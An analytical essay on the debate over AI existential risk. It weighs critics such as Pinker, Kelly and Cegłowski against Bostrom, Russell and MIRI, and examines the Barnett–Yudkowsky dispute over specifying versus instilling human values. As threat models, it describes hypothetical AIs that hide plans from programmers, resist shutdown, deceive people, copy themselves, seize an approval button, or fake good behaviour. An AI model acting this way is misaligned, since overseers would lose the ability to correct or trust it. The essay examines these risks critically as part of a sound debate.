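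Bostrom had not assumed that a superintelligence would be malicious or conscious. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes him calling his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning conscious experience, and notes that Searle never mentions this. MIRI compares the machine Bostrom had in mind to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but with the physical world as its board. Deep Blue's victory did not depend on whether it was conscious. Software can also do great damage without malice, as in 2012, when faulty trading programs cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

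Searle's version is a plain straw man, and he had less excuse than most because he was reviewing the book that contains the disclaimer. Brooks has a better defence, since he said he was answering a spate of press articles and remarks by famous people who didn't work in AI. If some of them did fear evil robots, he refuted a weak man, meaning a weak argument that someone did make.

Both men also thought proponents were saying that superintelligence was close. Searle wrote that, according to Bostrom, we would have computers as intelligent as ourselves "soon". But Bostrom was less confident of an early date than most experts. In a 2013 survey, the field's most cited authors gave a median date of 2050 for a 50 percent chance of AI that could do most human jobs, and 2070 for a 90 percent chance. Bostrom thought they gave too little probability to later dates.

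MIRI wanted to start work early because safe AI might take longer to build than AI. If AI were 200 years away and safe AI 250, safe AI would still come 50 years too late. This only partly answers Brooks. A problem two centuries away justifies spending less of today's money and talent than one 20 years away, so timing is a reasonable objection to how urgently proponents wanted the work done.

Brooks later came closer to the real argument by disputing something proponents did believe. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) reproduces a passage in which he dismisses the fear of AI "that has values different from ours". He has also argued that a program clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand the problems it was causing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We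 Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the program might well understand the problems but would not care about them unless its goal included them. The difference between knowing what people value and caring about it has since become a separate dispute.

### Pinker's two arguments

The psychologist Steven Pinker criticised the AI risk case in 2015 and, at greater length, in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Popular Science published an extract, *We're told to fear robots*, which contains two arguments that need to be judged separately.

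The first is that machines need not want power. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker writes. Humans combine intelligence with a desire to dominate because they evolved by competing with each other, but engineers could design an AI as obliging as the shmoos, cartoon creatures that cook themselves for people to eat. He thinks people who fear AI have projected "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

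Pinker offers this as a correction, but his first step is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom had already defended. Bostrom argued that power and resources help with almost any goal, even calculating the digits of pi, not that intelligence brings a lust for power. Russell gives the same answer to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who says that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless we build one in. Russell says a machine doesn't need to fear death to protect itself, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". The writer Michael Shermer borrowed Pinker's argument and received a similar reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. As a criticism of Bostrom, the argument is a straw man, and it doesn't address his premise about power-seeking.

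Pinker's second argument is against the newer story about misaligned goals. In this story, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, and one told to make people happy might put them all on dopamine drips. Pinker writes, "I am not making these up," which is true. He calls such stories self-refuting because they depend on two absurd premises: that the designers are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that the AI is clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant.

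Proponents don't need the premise that the AI is stupid. In a reply to Brooks and others, which MIRI reprints, Russell had described a machine that doesn't misinterpret its instructions. Its designers give it an objective that depends on only some of the things it can affect, and it often pushes the rest to extremes. In Pinker's own example, the objective includes the water level but not the town.

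Pinker later added, in a passage ArtsJournal reprinted as *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, that a system pursuing paperclips while oblivious to everything else would be "artificially stupid". That makes good judgement part of what "intelligent" means. Richard Loosemore, who used a similar argument against MIRI, foresaw the complaint that he had merely redefined superintelligence as "something smart enough not to do that". He replied that this is legitimate if there are substantive grounds for distinguishing two kinds of system. Pinker offers some grounds, since he counts the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence. But this is hard to reconcile with his first argument, that goals are separate from intelligence. If they are, a very intelligent system could have one terrible goal, so he has to give up one of the two claims.

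Pinker's point about the designers is much better. The argument for AI risk does depend on people giving a system considerable power without discovering what is wrong with it, and it is fair for him to ask why they would. He expects engineers to test and adjust AI as they do other technology. Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, which is what proponents are trying to do. He adds that advanced societies had such a culture when they produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. Those accidents show that testing can fail, but people can still reasonably disagree about how often it would fail with AI.

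### Kelly's single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objected to the idea of intelligence behind the debate. His 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, lists five assumptions that he says have no evidence: AI is already getting smarter exponentially, we will make it general-purpose, we can make human intelligence in silicon, intelligence can expand without limit, and an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems. His main reply is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no human could do, and nobody can rank a squirrel, a parrot and an octopus by intelligence.

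Kelly names his target, a graph in Bostrom's book that shows intelligence as a single rising line. The graph exists, and people did reason from pictures like it. Grace (2015) sets out an argument she calls superficially plausible, that human brains are nearly identical, so the human range of intelligence must be a narrow band that AI will cross very quickly. Kelly's criticism seriously weakens that argument, because without a single scale there is no band to cross.

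Kelly's argument is much weaker against the AI risk case, which only needs machines to outdo us at work that confers power. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" is meaningless too. Yet chimpanzees survive only because we allow it. Kelly also argues that engineering involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones. Russell's example doesn't answer this, but humans are generalists too, and we dominate many animals that beat us at particular tasks.

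Two of the other assumptions misstate the leading proponents' views. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), two proponents had already denied that AI capabilities in general progress exponentially. Kelly asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the best-known believer in exponential technology, who told him that AI improves one level at a time while the effort behind it grows exponentially. As for unlimited intelligence, MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies to another critic, Ernest Davis, that Bostrom never said intelligence could be infinite or make a machine omnipotent, and that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without infinite intelligence or omnipotence.

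Kelly's better question is why the limit of intelligence should be far above us. He also argues that thought alone can't cure cancer, because scientists need experiments, and experiments take time. That is a strong objection to scenarios in which an AI takes over in days, but it doesn't rule out slower ones. There is a separate dispute about whether the case for AI risk depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden rise from below human ability to far above it.

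### Cegłowski's six premises

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, took more trouble than most critics to state the argument before attacking it. In the talk Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he gives Bostrom six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary arrangement of matter.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, some perhaps far more intelligent than ours.
4. Computers can still get much smaller and faster.
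5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. Such a mind would want to improve itself, over and over.

Kelly describes his opponents as believing in limitless intelligence, while Cegłowski describes them as believing that there is probably a limit but no reason to think we are near it. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) praises him for laying out Bostrom's argument well and corrects only what it calls minor points. Its example is Cegłowski's premise 6, that every intelligent machine would want to improve itself. Bostrom had said only that self-improvement would be useful for many goals.

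The correction matters to at least one of his objections. Cegłowski says that the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who did nothing but smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*. One counterexample would refute the claim that every intelligent being wants to improve itself, but not the claim that most goals would give such a being a reason to. MIRI says the roommate suggests that AI with limited ambitions may be possible, but adds that someone would have to work out how to build it and that companies would make more money from ambitious AI.

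Other objections dispute the premises fairly. Cegłowski says Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, so a great advantage in intelligence need not bring control. MIRI answers that an AI with an internet connection could pay someone to fetch the cat, and that people are easier to persuade or hire than cats. Cegłowski also rejects the orthogonality thesis by name, because he thinks complex minds probably have complex motives, and jokes that a paperclip maximiser would spend its time writing poems about paperclips. MIRI replies, much as Häggström later did to Müller and Cannon, that such a machine would judge the poems by how many paperclips they produced.

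When Cegłowski criticized the idea of runaway self-improvement, he was attacking a claim MIRI actually relied on. MIRI ended its reply to him with five propositions and said that giving up any one of them would make it much more sympathetic to his view. One was that self-improvement could become a feedback loop with doubling times "closer to weeks than to years".

In the second half of the talk, Cegłowski turns to the kind of people who believe in AI risk. He compares them to visitors in funny robes who offer flawless arguments that a UFO is coming, and says that the robes should count for more than the arguments. MIRI accepts that an idea's strangeness is some evidence against it, but points out that judging people this way would also mean dismissing anyone whose unusual belief happened to be true. Cegłowski says openly that he is setting the arguments aside, so the comparison isn't a straw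 man, but it can't show which of the arguments is wrong.

He also tells a story about a joke-writing robot that becomes so funny that humanity dies laughing. He calls it a caricature of Bostrom's argument and says he is telling it to "vaccinate" the audience. Labelling it a caricature is honest, but Aikin and Casey objected that people use straw men to end discussions early, and vaccinating an audience against an argument is meant to do the same.

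### The Etzioni survey

Some of the dispute was about who was worried about AI risk. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) observed that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers. It then quoted an AI researcher, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, by Scott Alexander, countered a list of sceptics with a list of distinguished AI researchers who took the risk seriously. Etzioni ran a survey the following year.

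AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the field's main professional association sent an anonymous questionnaire on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, people with long and distinguished careers in AI. The only question, which followed a quoted definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's book, was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied.

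| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

*MIT Technology Review* published Etzioni's article that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". AI Impacts cites it under a milder headline, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". Etzioni reached these conclusions by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and adding the last two rows together. BioEdge repeated the result as 92 percent and included some of the fellows' comments, such as "Centuries most likely. But not never."

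Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and that someone who expects it in 40 years may still be very worried about it. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was counted among the experts who supposedly saw no danger. By the same logic, they said, we should ignore the risks of climate change. They also quoted Bostrom's statement that "it is no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is near.

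Dafoe and Russell are right about this, and it is enough to refute the headline. Their other evidence is weaker. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that the effects would be bad or extremely bad. But "on balance bad" includes many outcomes besides extinction. Bostrom's surveys also had a lower response rate than Etzioni's, at 31 percent across all the groups he approached.

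In a separate 2016 survey, AI researchers answered a more useful question, whether Russell's argument about the dangers of advanced AI pointed at an important problem. According to Slate Star Codex, 70 percent thought the problem was at least moderately important and 11 percent thought it wasn't real. Only 5 percent ranked it among the most important problems in the field. So Etzioni was wrong to say that experts saw no threat, though he could accurately have said that few gave it priority.

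In a response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and said his main point had been the need for data. He did not explain how anyone could infer from an answer about dates whether the experts were worried. His article misrepresented both Bostrom's argument and some of the people he had surveyed.

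### Russell's replies, and where they overreach

In a 2019 article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, Russell collects the objections he had met most often. Many AI researchers told him that we could always switch a dangerous machine off. He replies that a superintelligent machine would have taken precautions, since it can't finish its task once it is off. He says we can no more switch it off than beat AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". His reply is convincing for a machine that is already superintelligent, but it doesn't show that people would fail to switch off weaker machines that misbehaved earlier.

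The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that when to start work depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, since companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI, which he likens to preparing to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe.

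Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg complained that people who talk about AI's risks forget its benefits, such as safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell replies that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns aren't against electricity. After Chernobyl, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the earlier rate, so a safety failure can also deprive people of the benefits.

Russell is less fair when he describes his opponents as a group. He begins with three arguments that "hardly merit refutation", including the claim that superhuman AI is no threat because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He says he read or heard these arguments but gives no names, which makes them look like Aikin and Casey's hollow man. At least one has a real source, since Kelly's essay contains the argument that no physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence can't be either.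 But Kelly had other arguments, and Russell would have done better to name him and answer the question of where the limit lies.

He also quotes a report by AI researchers that says no "race of superhuman robots" is on the horizon "or probably even possible". He takes them to mean that human-level AI is impossible, a much stronger claim than the sentence he quotes. He concludes that sceptics "have not even tried to explain" why superintelligent AI will never be developed, although he has just spent several paragraphs answering Kelly's attempt to explain it.

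### Three popular arguments at their best

Much criticism of the AI risk case appears in interviews and opinion pieces, where critics rarely state their premises. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed three of the critics' arguments step by step. They were more concerned with giving a plausible version of the reasoning than with capturing what any particular critic had meant.

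The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI does now, such as misinformation and biased decisions. According to the argument, such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of these things is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present harm.

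They find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, such as whether to spend effort cleaning up biased training data.

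According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, malice and poor regulation. We already have good reasons to tackle those failings, the argument goes, so there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing these failings would reduce many risks, but they doubt the conclusion because finding out which failings matter most may require studying takeovers.

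They also see a dilemma in the premise. Suppose several researchers each do blameless work, and the results are dangerous in combination. If nobody showed any frailty, the premise is false. If the defender insists that somebody must have, then every technological disaster counts as a result of human frailty, and the premise no longer helps us decide what to do about AI.

The Checkpoints Argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop before disaster. Pinker's advice to anyone who fears an all-powerful evil computer is "Don't build one." Others note that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without them. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

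Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work after someone has built a superintelligence, because it could earn money, deceive people, break into networks and copy itself. They think stopping earlier is more promising, but that would require people to recognise the danger and agree to act. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined it. Uuk, one of Swoboda's colleagues on the paper, works for that institute, but the companies' response is easy to check.

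Swoboda and colleagues' case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which makes the machine better than us at planning and persuasion from the start. A critic who expects slow progress can answer that we would meet many weaker systems first and learn from them. The checkpoints argument is still the only one of the three that, if sound, would give us reason to think catastrophe less likely. The other two are about where to direct money and attention, and someone could accept both while putting the risk at 50 percent. Swoboda and colleagues say they chose these three for their popularity. A proponent who cited the paper as a refutation of critics in general would be weak-manning those critics, since it doesn't assess Kelly's doubts about general intelligence or most of Cegłowski's objections.

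### What proponents told the public

Critics can reasonably answer the charge of straw-manning by saying that proponents' own examples invited these readings. The paperclip maximiser is the most famous example. In Bostrom's book, paperclips are one arbitrary goal among several, alongside digits of pi and grains of sand, and his point about resources applies to all of them. His argument doesn't require anyone to give a careless order or the machine to misunderstand one. But the example is easy to read as a story about a factory computer that follows its instructions too literally, and both Pinker and Cegłowski read it that way.

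Russell's own comparisons made his argument easy to misread. He had likened the problem to the genie in the lamp and to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, placed Russell's book among stories of machines "catastrophically misinterpreting human desires". Russell's actual claim is that people will write down the wrong objective and the machine will pursue it correctly.

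Proponents' own language accounts for some of the talk of godlike machines. Cegłowski quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines tiny factories releasing nerve gas "from every square meter of the globe". When the AI researcher François Chollet complained that proponents treat intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects, MIRI (2017) called this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. MIRI had a serious point, but a critic who concludes from such remarks that proponents believe in something close to magic is exaggerating a view they do hold.

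The rejoinder doesn't excuse the critics who wrote about consciousness and hatred. In December 2014, a month after Brooks's post, proponents writing for the World Economic Forum said they feared that AI would kill us as a side effect of something else, not that it would "wake up" and want to kill us. Russell called the idea of spontaneously evil machines "just silly" in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. The Terminator pictures that often illustrate the subject are poor evidence of what these proponents believed.

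A whole movement also isn't responsible for what some of its members tell the public. Bostrom is responsible for his nerve gas example and Russell for his genie comparison, but neither is responsible for every blog post that takes their side. Some proponents have corrected their allies. After the blog Wait But Why published two very popular posts on superintelligence, Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, listed details he thought needed correction, even though he agreed with the posts in general and they were winning people over to his side.

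Even if the misleading paperclip example gave Pinker every reason to think the machine was stupid, his criticism would still leave Bostrom's argument about resources unanswered. The confusion persisted in June 2026, when Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended Cegłowski's talk as a reply to Bostrom's "paperclip-maximizer scenario". Proponents who still use the example could prevent much of this confusion by adding that the machine may understand perfectly well what people want, and that it could pursue paperclips even if nobody had asked for them.

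## Whether the argument about human values was changed after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and people soon noticed that it usually did what they meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Some thought this undermined MIRI's long-standing warning that it would be hard to give an AI human values. Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger answered that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that their worry was whether it would care about them. Their critics thought this changed the original argument. Both sides quote texts going back to 2007, so we can check what MIRI said before GPT-4.

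### Genies, smiles and a broom

The oldest of these texts, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), tells a parable. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't reach her. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes, moving her away from the centre by hurling her body into the air.

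If you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building, you could forbid explosions, but she might then fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. You care about her life, her health, her state of mind and, to a lesser extent, the family dog, and any short wish leaves something out. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He says that a finite description could capture all the judgements you would make, but it would not be short.

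In 2013, Bensinger applied the idea to AI in an essay answering Richard Loosemore, who thought, as Pinker later did, that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant. Bensinger agreed that it would. His slogan was "the genie knows, but doesn't care." Programmers have to write an AI's first goals before it is clever enough to interpret them. By the time it understands what they should have written, it is already pursuing the goals they wrote and has no reason to stop. Bensinger considered telling the AI to follow the true meaning of its instructions, but somebody would have to code that too, which he thought looked at least as difficult as programming good values directly.

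Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford in May 2016, which MIRI's *AI Alignment* reproduces in shortened form. He borrowed an example from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Yudkowsky wrote the broom's goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score:

U(broom) = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

Mickey would take off points for a flooded workshop and many more for a death, but the broom's rule includes neither penalty. The broom can also never be certain that the cauldron is full, so it always gains a little by adding more water.

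To explain why alignment is hard, Yudkowsky imagined programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. At first it makes people happy. When it becomes more capable, it proposes injecting people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving drugs. It then plans to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, realises that the programmers would object, and hides the plan. Eventually it fills the galaxies within reach with microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky calls this problem edge instantiation, meaning that optimising hard enough for a goal tends to produce an extreme outcome that nobody had in mind.

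Soares (2017) used the broom again in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. He called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI and said the serious question was how to make sure the objectives we specify are correct. But he thought the most important part of alignment was checking that an AI's internal goals match the ones its developers are training it for. He pointed out that natural selection favoured humans only for passing on their genes, yet we ended up with many other goals and invented birth control.

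### Understanding, specifying and caring

These texts contain several ideas that people often run together. The dispute is easier to follow if we separate three claims:

| Claim | Did MIRI make it before GPT-4? | Effect of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not understand human values | No, if the AI is a superintelligence | Strong evidence against it |
| It is hard to specify human values in a usable form | Yes | Barnett says it weakens the claim; MIRI disputes how much that matters |
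| It is hard to make an AI care about human values | Yes | Disputed |

MIRI expected a superintelligence to understand people, and critics who say otherwise are attacking a straw man. Bensinger's genie understands its programmers, and the AI in the smile story understands them well enough to deceive them. In the notes to his talk, which he posted on a forum for effective altruists as *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, Soares wrote that an AI may learn a great deal about human language and concepts, but that this knowledge won't "leak out" and change its objective. He also thought people could plausibly build a system that learns what we value, just as they had built systems that recognise cats without being able to define a cat by hand.

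MIRI did misjudge when AI would become good at language. After GPT-4, Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language skills so early, before AI could match humans at science in general. He called this "an update to some of our models of AI".

One critic went further and said Yudkowsky had clearly thought that AI would not understand human concepts until it was superintelligent or very nearly so. As some support for this, Barnett cited Yudkowsky's praise in 2010 for someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". But that person was comparing language with chess, where computers took a few decades to get from playing legal moves to beating grandmasters. The remark suggests that Yudkowsky expected AI to progress fairly quickly from understanding language to controlling Earth's destiny, but it doesn't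 show that he considered language a large part of the alignment problem.

### Barnett's case about specification

Matthew Barnett, who later made the motte-and-bailey accusation in the discussion of George Eliot's machines, gave the most careful version of the charge in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He accepted that MIRI had never expected AI to fail to understand human values, and had always thought it would be hard to make an AI care about them. But he argued that MIRI had also said those values would be hard to specify, that GPT-4 made this look easier, and that MIRI should therefore be somewhat more optimistic.

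Barnett used "specification" to mean a function that takes any outcome and outputs a judgment of how good it is. People have to be able to consult the function and connect it to other programs. An AI that merely understands our values doesn't provide one, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to providing such a function, because someone can describe an outcome to it, ask whether it is good, and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

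A reader named Linch offered a comparison that Barnett largely accepted. Suppose someone in 2000 had learned that a 100-line program could specify human values perfectly. Alignment would still be unsolved, because an AI might not pursue what the program recommended, but one obstacle would be gone. GPT-4 is far longer than 100 lines, and its judgement is imperfect. Barnett said that length mattered less than having an explicit, cheap representation of human values that developers could use in training.

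Barnett had good evidence that MIRI once considered the difficulty of specifying human values a serious obstacle. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Yudkowsky had listed the complexity of human values among five theses that he said implied a friendly AI would be much harder to build than an unfriendly one. Barnett later quoted a still plainer passage from Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for. The reason it gives for expecting difficulty is that "niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

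The abstract of the Stanford talk also supports him. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks whether we could get an arbitrarily powerful agent to move one strawberry onto a plate safely if we could formally specify its preferences. The question seems to assume that the agent will pursue whatever preferences we write down, so the remaining problem is knowing what to write.

Barnett also anticipated the reply that ordinary human judgement isn't good enough. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump essay was about the judgements "you would make", not those of an ideal moral philosopher. Yudkowsky has written that he isn't asking for perfect values, only for an AI that does not kill everyone. If MIRI now demanded better moral judgement than a human's, it would be raising its own standard.

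Barnett had less evidence about how much MIRI should change its view. He quotes Soares as having long said that "the lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at anything at all, rather than deciding what to point it at. If that is right, even fully solving specification would leave most of the difficulty.

### Yudkowsky's ball bearings

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans approve of. He distinguished what an AI predicts from what it prefers, and said that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about the AI's preferences.

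He explained that the complexity of human values matters because we have no reliable way to put any goal into an AI's preferences. An unreliable method might work if we only had to convey a single bit of information, one yes or no, but human values contain far more than that, so there is much more to get wrong. Better predictions may be necessary, but they do not remove this obstacle, just as smoother ball bearings would not make a perpetual motion machine possible.

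Readers later put a version of this argument into numbers. Suppose that it takes N bits to describe human values and that chance alone determines an AI's goals. Then, even if we assume that its goals have a description of the right length:

P(the AI has our values) = 1/2<sup>N</sup>

If an AI's goals were drawn by lottery, the chance of matching values that take 20 bits to specify would be about one in a million. One reader objected that complexity therefore adds little to the argument, because such an AI would almost certainly miss even quite simple values. Complexity matters more if developers have some control. If they can reliably set k of the N bits and leave the rest to chance, the probability rises to 1/2<sup>N−k</sup>, so they might manage a simple goal but not a complicated one. Nobody knows N or k, and training isn't a lottery, so the formula only illustrates the reasoning.

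Yudkowsky's reply is convincing against people who think MIRI expected AI to misunderstand us, but Barnett wasn't one of them, so on this point MIRI's side was attacking a straw man. Barnett answered by quoting two passages from his post that rejected that reading, and guessed that Yudkowsky was replying to "a stock character" who stood for everyone who had made worse arguments. Barnett has since edited the post, but he quoted those passages in his first answer, so they were probably in the post when Yudkowsky replied.

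The two men also had different situations in mind. In the broom story, Mickey writes down a utility function and the broom maximises exactly that function, so specifying the goal also sets the broom's preferences. That is why Yudkowsky can say the old examples were about preferences, and Barnett can say they were about specification. When developers train an AI instead of writing its goals, specifying a goal and getting the AI to adopt it are separate steps. They might have an excellent description of human values and still be unable to make the AI pursue it.

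Bensinger's slogan has the same ambiguity. As Barnett pointed out, the 2013 genie cares intensely about the objective it received, but not about what its programmers intended. Someone who now uses the slogan to mean that an AI may ignore even a well-written objective is describing a different failure.

### Asking GPT what's good

One reader summed up the exchange as an imaginary dialogue. Yudkowsky's side says that human values are complex, so an AI won't come to care about them by chance. Barnett's side says that a very short message, a piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what's good, now points to roughly the right values. Barnett considered this a reasonably accurate summary. In terms of the formula, he was saying that N had become much smaller.

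A defender of MIRI's position replied that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what's good, but nobody thinks the telephone solved part of the alignment problem. The defender argued that GPT-4 would be good news only if it came with a specific plan for using it.

Others thought the phone was a bad comparison because a stranger would lack the context for a decision, think more slowly than the AI and perhaps understand less. A language model could be part of the AI and advise it on every decision, using the same information the AI has. This is a good reply to the complaint that phoning a friend is impractical, but it doesn't explain why the AI would follow the advice.

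Yudkowsky raised that difficulty in a later exchange with Barnett. A function that scores outcomes has to exist somewhere in the physical world, for example as a person who presses a button to show approval. An AI that wants the button pressed could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic about supervision, arguing that it is usually easier to evaluate work than to produce it, and that people could use tools without goals of their own to help them monitor an AI. By this stage they disagreed about whether we can supervise AI more capable than ourselves, and their old essays can't settle that.

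Barnett's proposal also has to deal with edge instantiation. A judge that gives good answers about ordinary outcomes might give bad ones about the strange outcomes that a powerful optimiser would find. GPT-4's record is therefore good evidence that developers can specify everyday tasks such as filling a cauldron, but much weaker evidence that they could safely let a superintelligence pursue the highest score GPT-4 would give.

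Another commenter argued that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to point to, including the wrong ones, so the improvement matters only if the goal we want has become easier to point to than its rivals. If training would sooner produce an AI that fakes good behaviour than one that shares our values, it doesn't help that both are now simpler to describe.

MIRI's defenders asked how, concretely, good language skills would make superintelligence safer. One critic suggested making AI systems reason in text so that people could read their thoughts. MIRI was already interested in this idea, and Yudkowsky agreed that it had some value. He said the central role of language models made success slightly more likely, but the rise of deep learning made it far less likely, because nobody can see what such systems are doing inside. He had changed his views in response to the new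 technology, becoming more pessimistic overall.

### How anyone could tell that an AI cares

If the argument is really about caring, we need some idea of what caring would look like. One commenter asked why Yudkowsky's side thought GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them. Developers first train such a model to predict text, but that alone tells us little about what goes on inside it. They then train it on human feedback, which changes how it behaves. The commenter asked what evidence could show that the feedback training had left its motives unchanged.

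A sceptic replied by comparing GPT-4 with a person. Someone asked for a dangerous recipe may wonder who is asking, consider the consequences and consult their own values. When a model answers straight away, its first word, "Sorry" or "Here", largely determines whether it refuses or complies. The sceptic doubted that such a brief process should be called motivation. This is a reasonable objection for a model that answers at once, but it applies less well to one that reasons at length first.

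Another defender of MIRI's position was willing to say that current models do care about our preferences. In this commenter's view, the difficulty was always making powerful AIs care robustly. Such AIs would need to have no competing goals, keep behaving well in new situations, and remain reliable when they pursued their goals much harder. The commenter said it would be a reason for optimism if developers could build language models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

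That answer is helpful because it gives a result that would count against the pessimists, and it also narrows the claim. GPT-4's good behaviour is some evidence against the view that developers can't make an AI care at all, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would care robustly. Proponents who mean the narrower claim should say so, and say how robust is enough, before the next model arrives.

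### The note on the old essay

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the Outcome Pump essay. He said that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have great difficulty understanding human values. He wrote that the example was about the complexity of human values, not about an AI, and that this complexity matters because of what we would need a superintelligence to want.

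The note is right that the essay makes no such prediction. The pump doesn't understand English, but as Bensinger had pointed out the year before, nothing important depends on that, because a pump that was good at conversation would still need the right goal. Yudkowsky's remark that the essay isn't about AI is literally true but rather unhelpful, and one reader called it implausible. The essay discusses how to deal with genies of greater and lesser intelligence, and the note says that the essay's point belongs to a larger argument about AI.

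Barnett replied that he couldn't tell whether the note was aimed at him, but that he had never made the claim it rejected. He objected to people using the parable to argue that alignment is hard, not to the parable itself. With a function that reliably scores outcomes, he thought, an AI would only have to care about that function, which was a simpler target than everything people value. He described this as progress on outer alignment (choosing the right objective) rather than inner alignment (getting the AI to adopt it).

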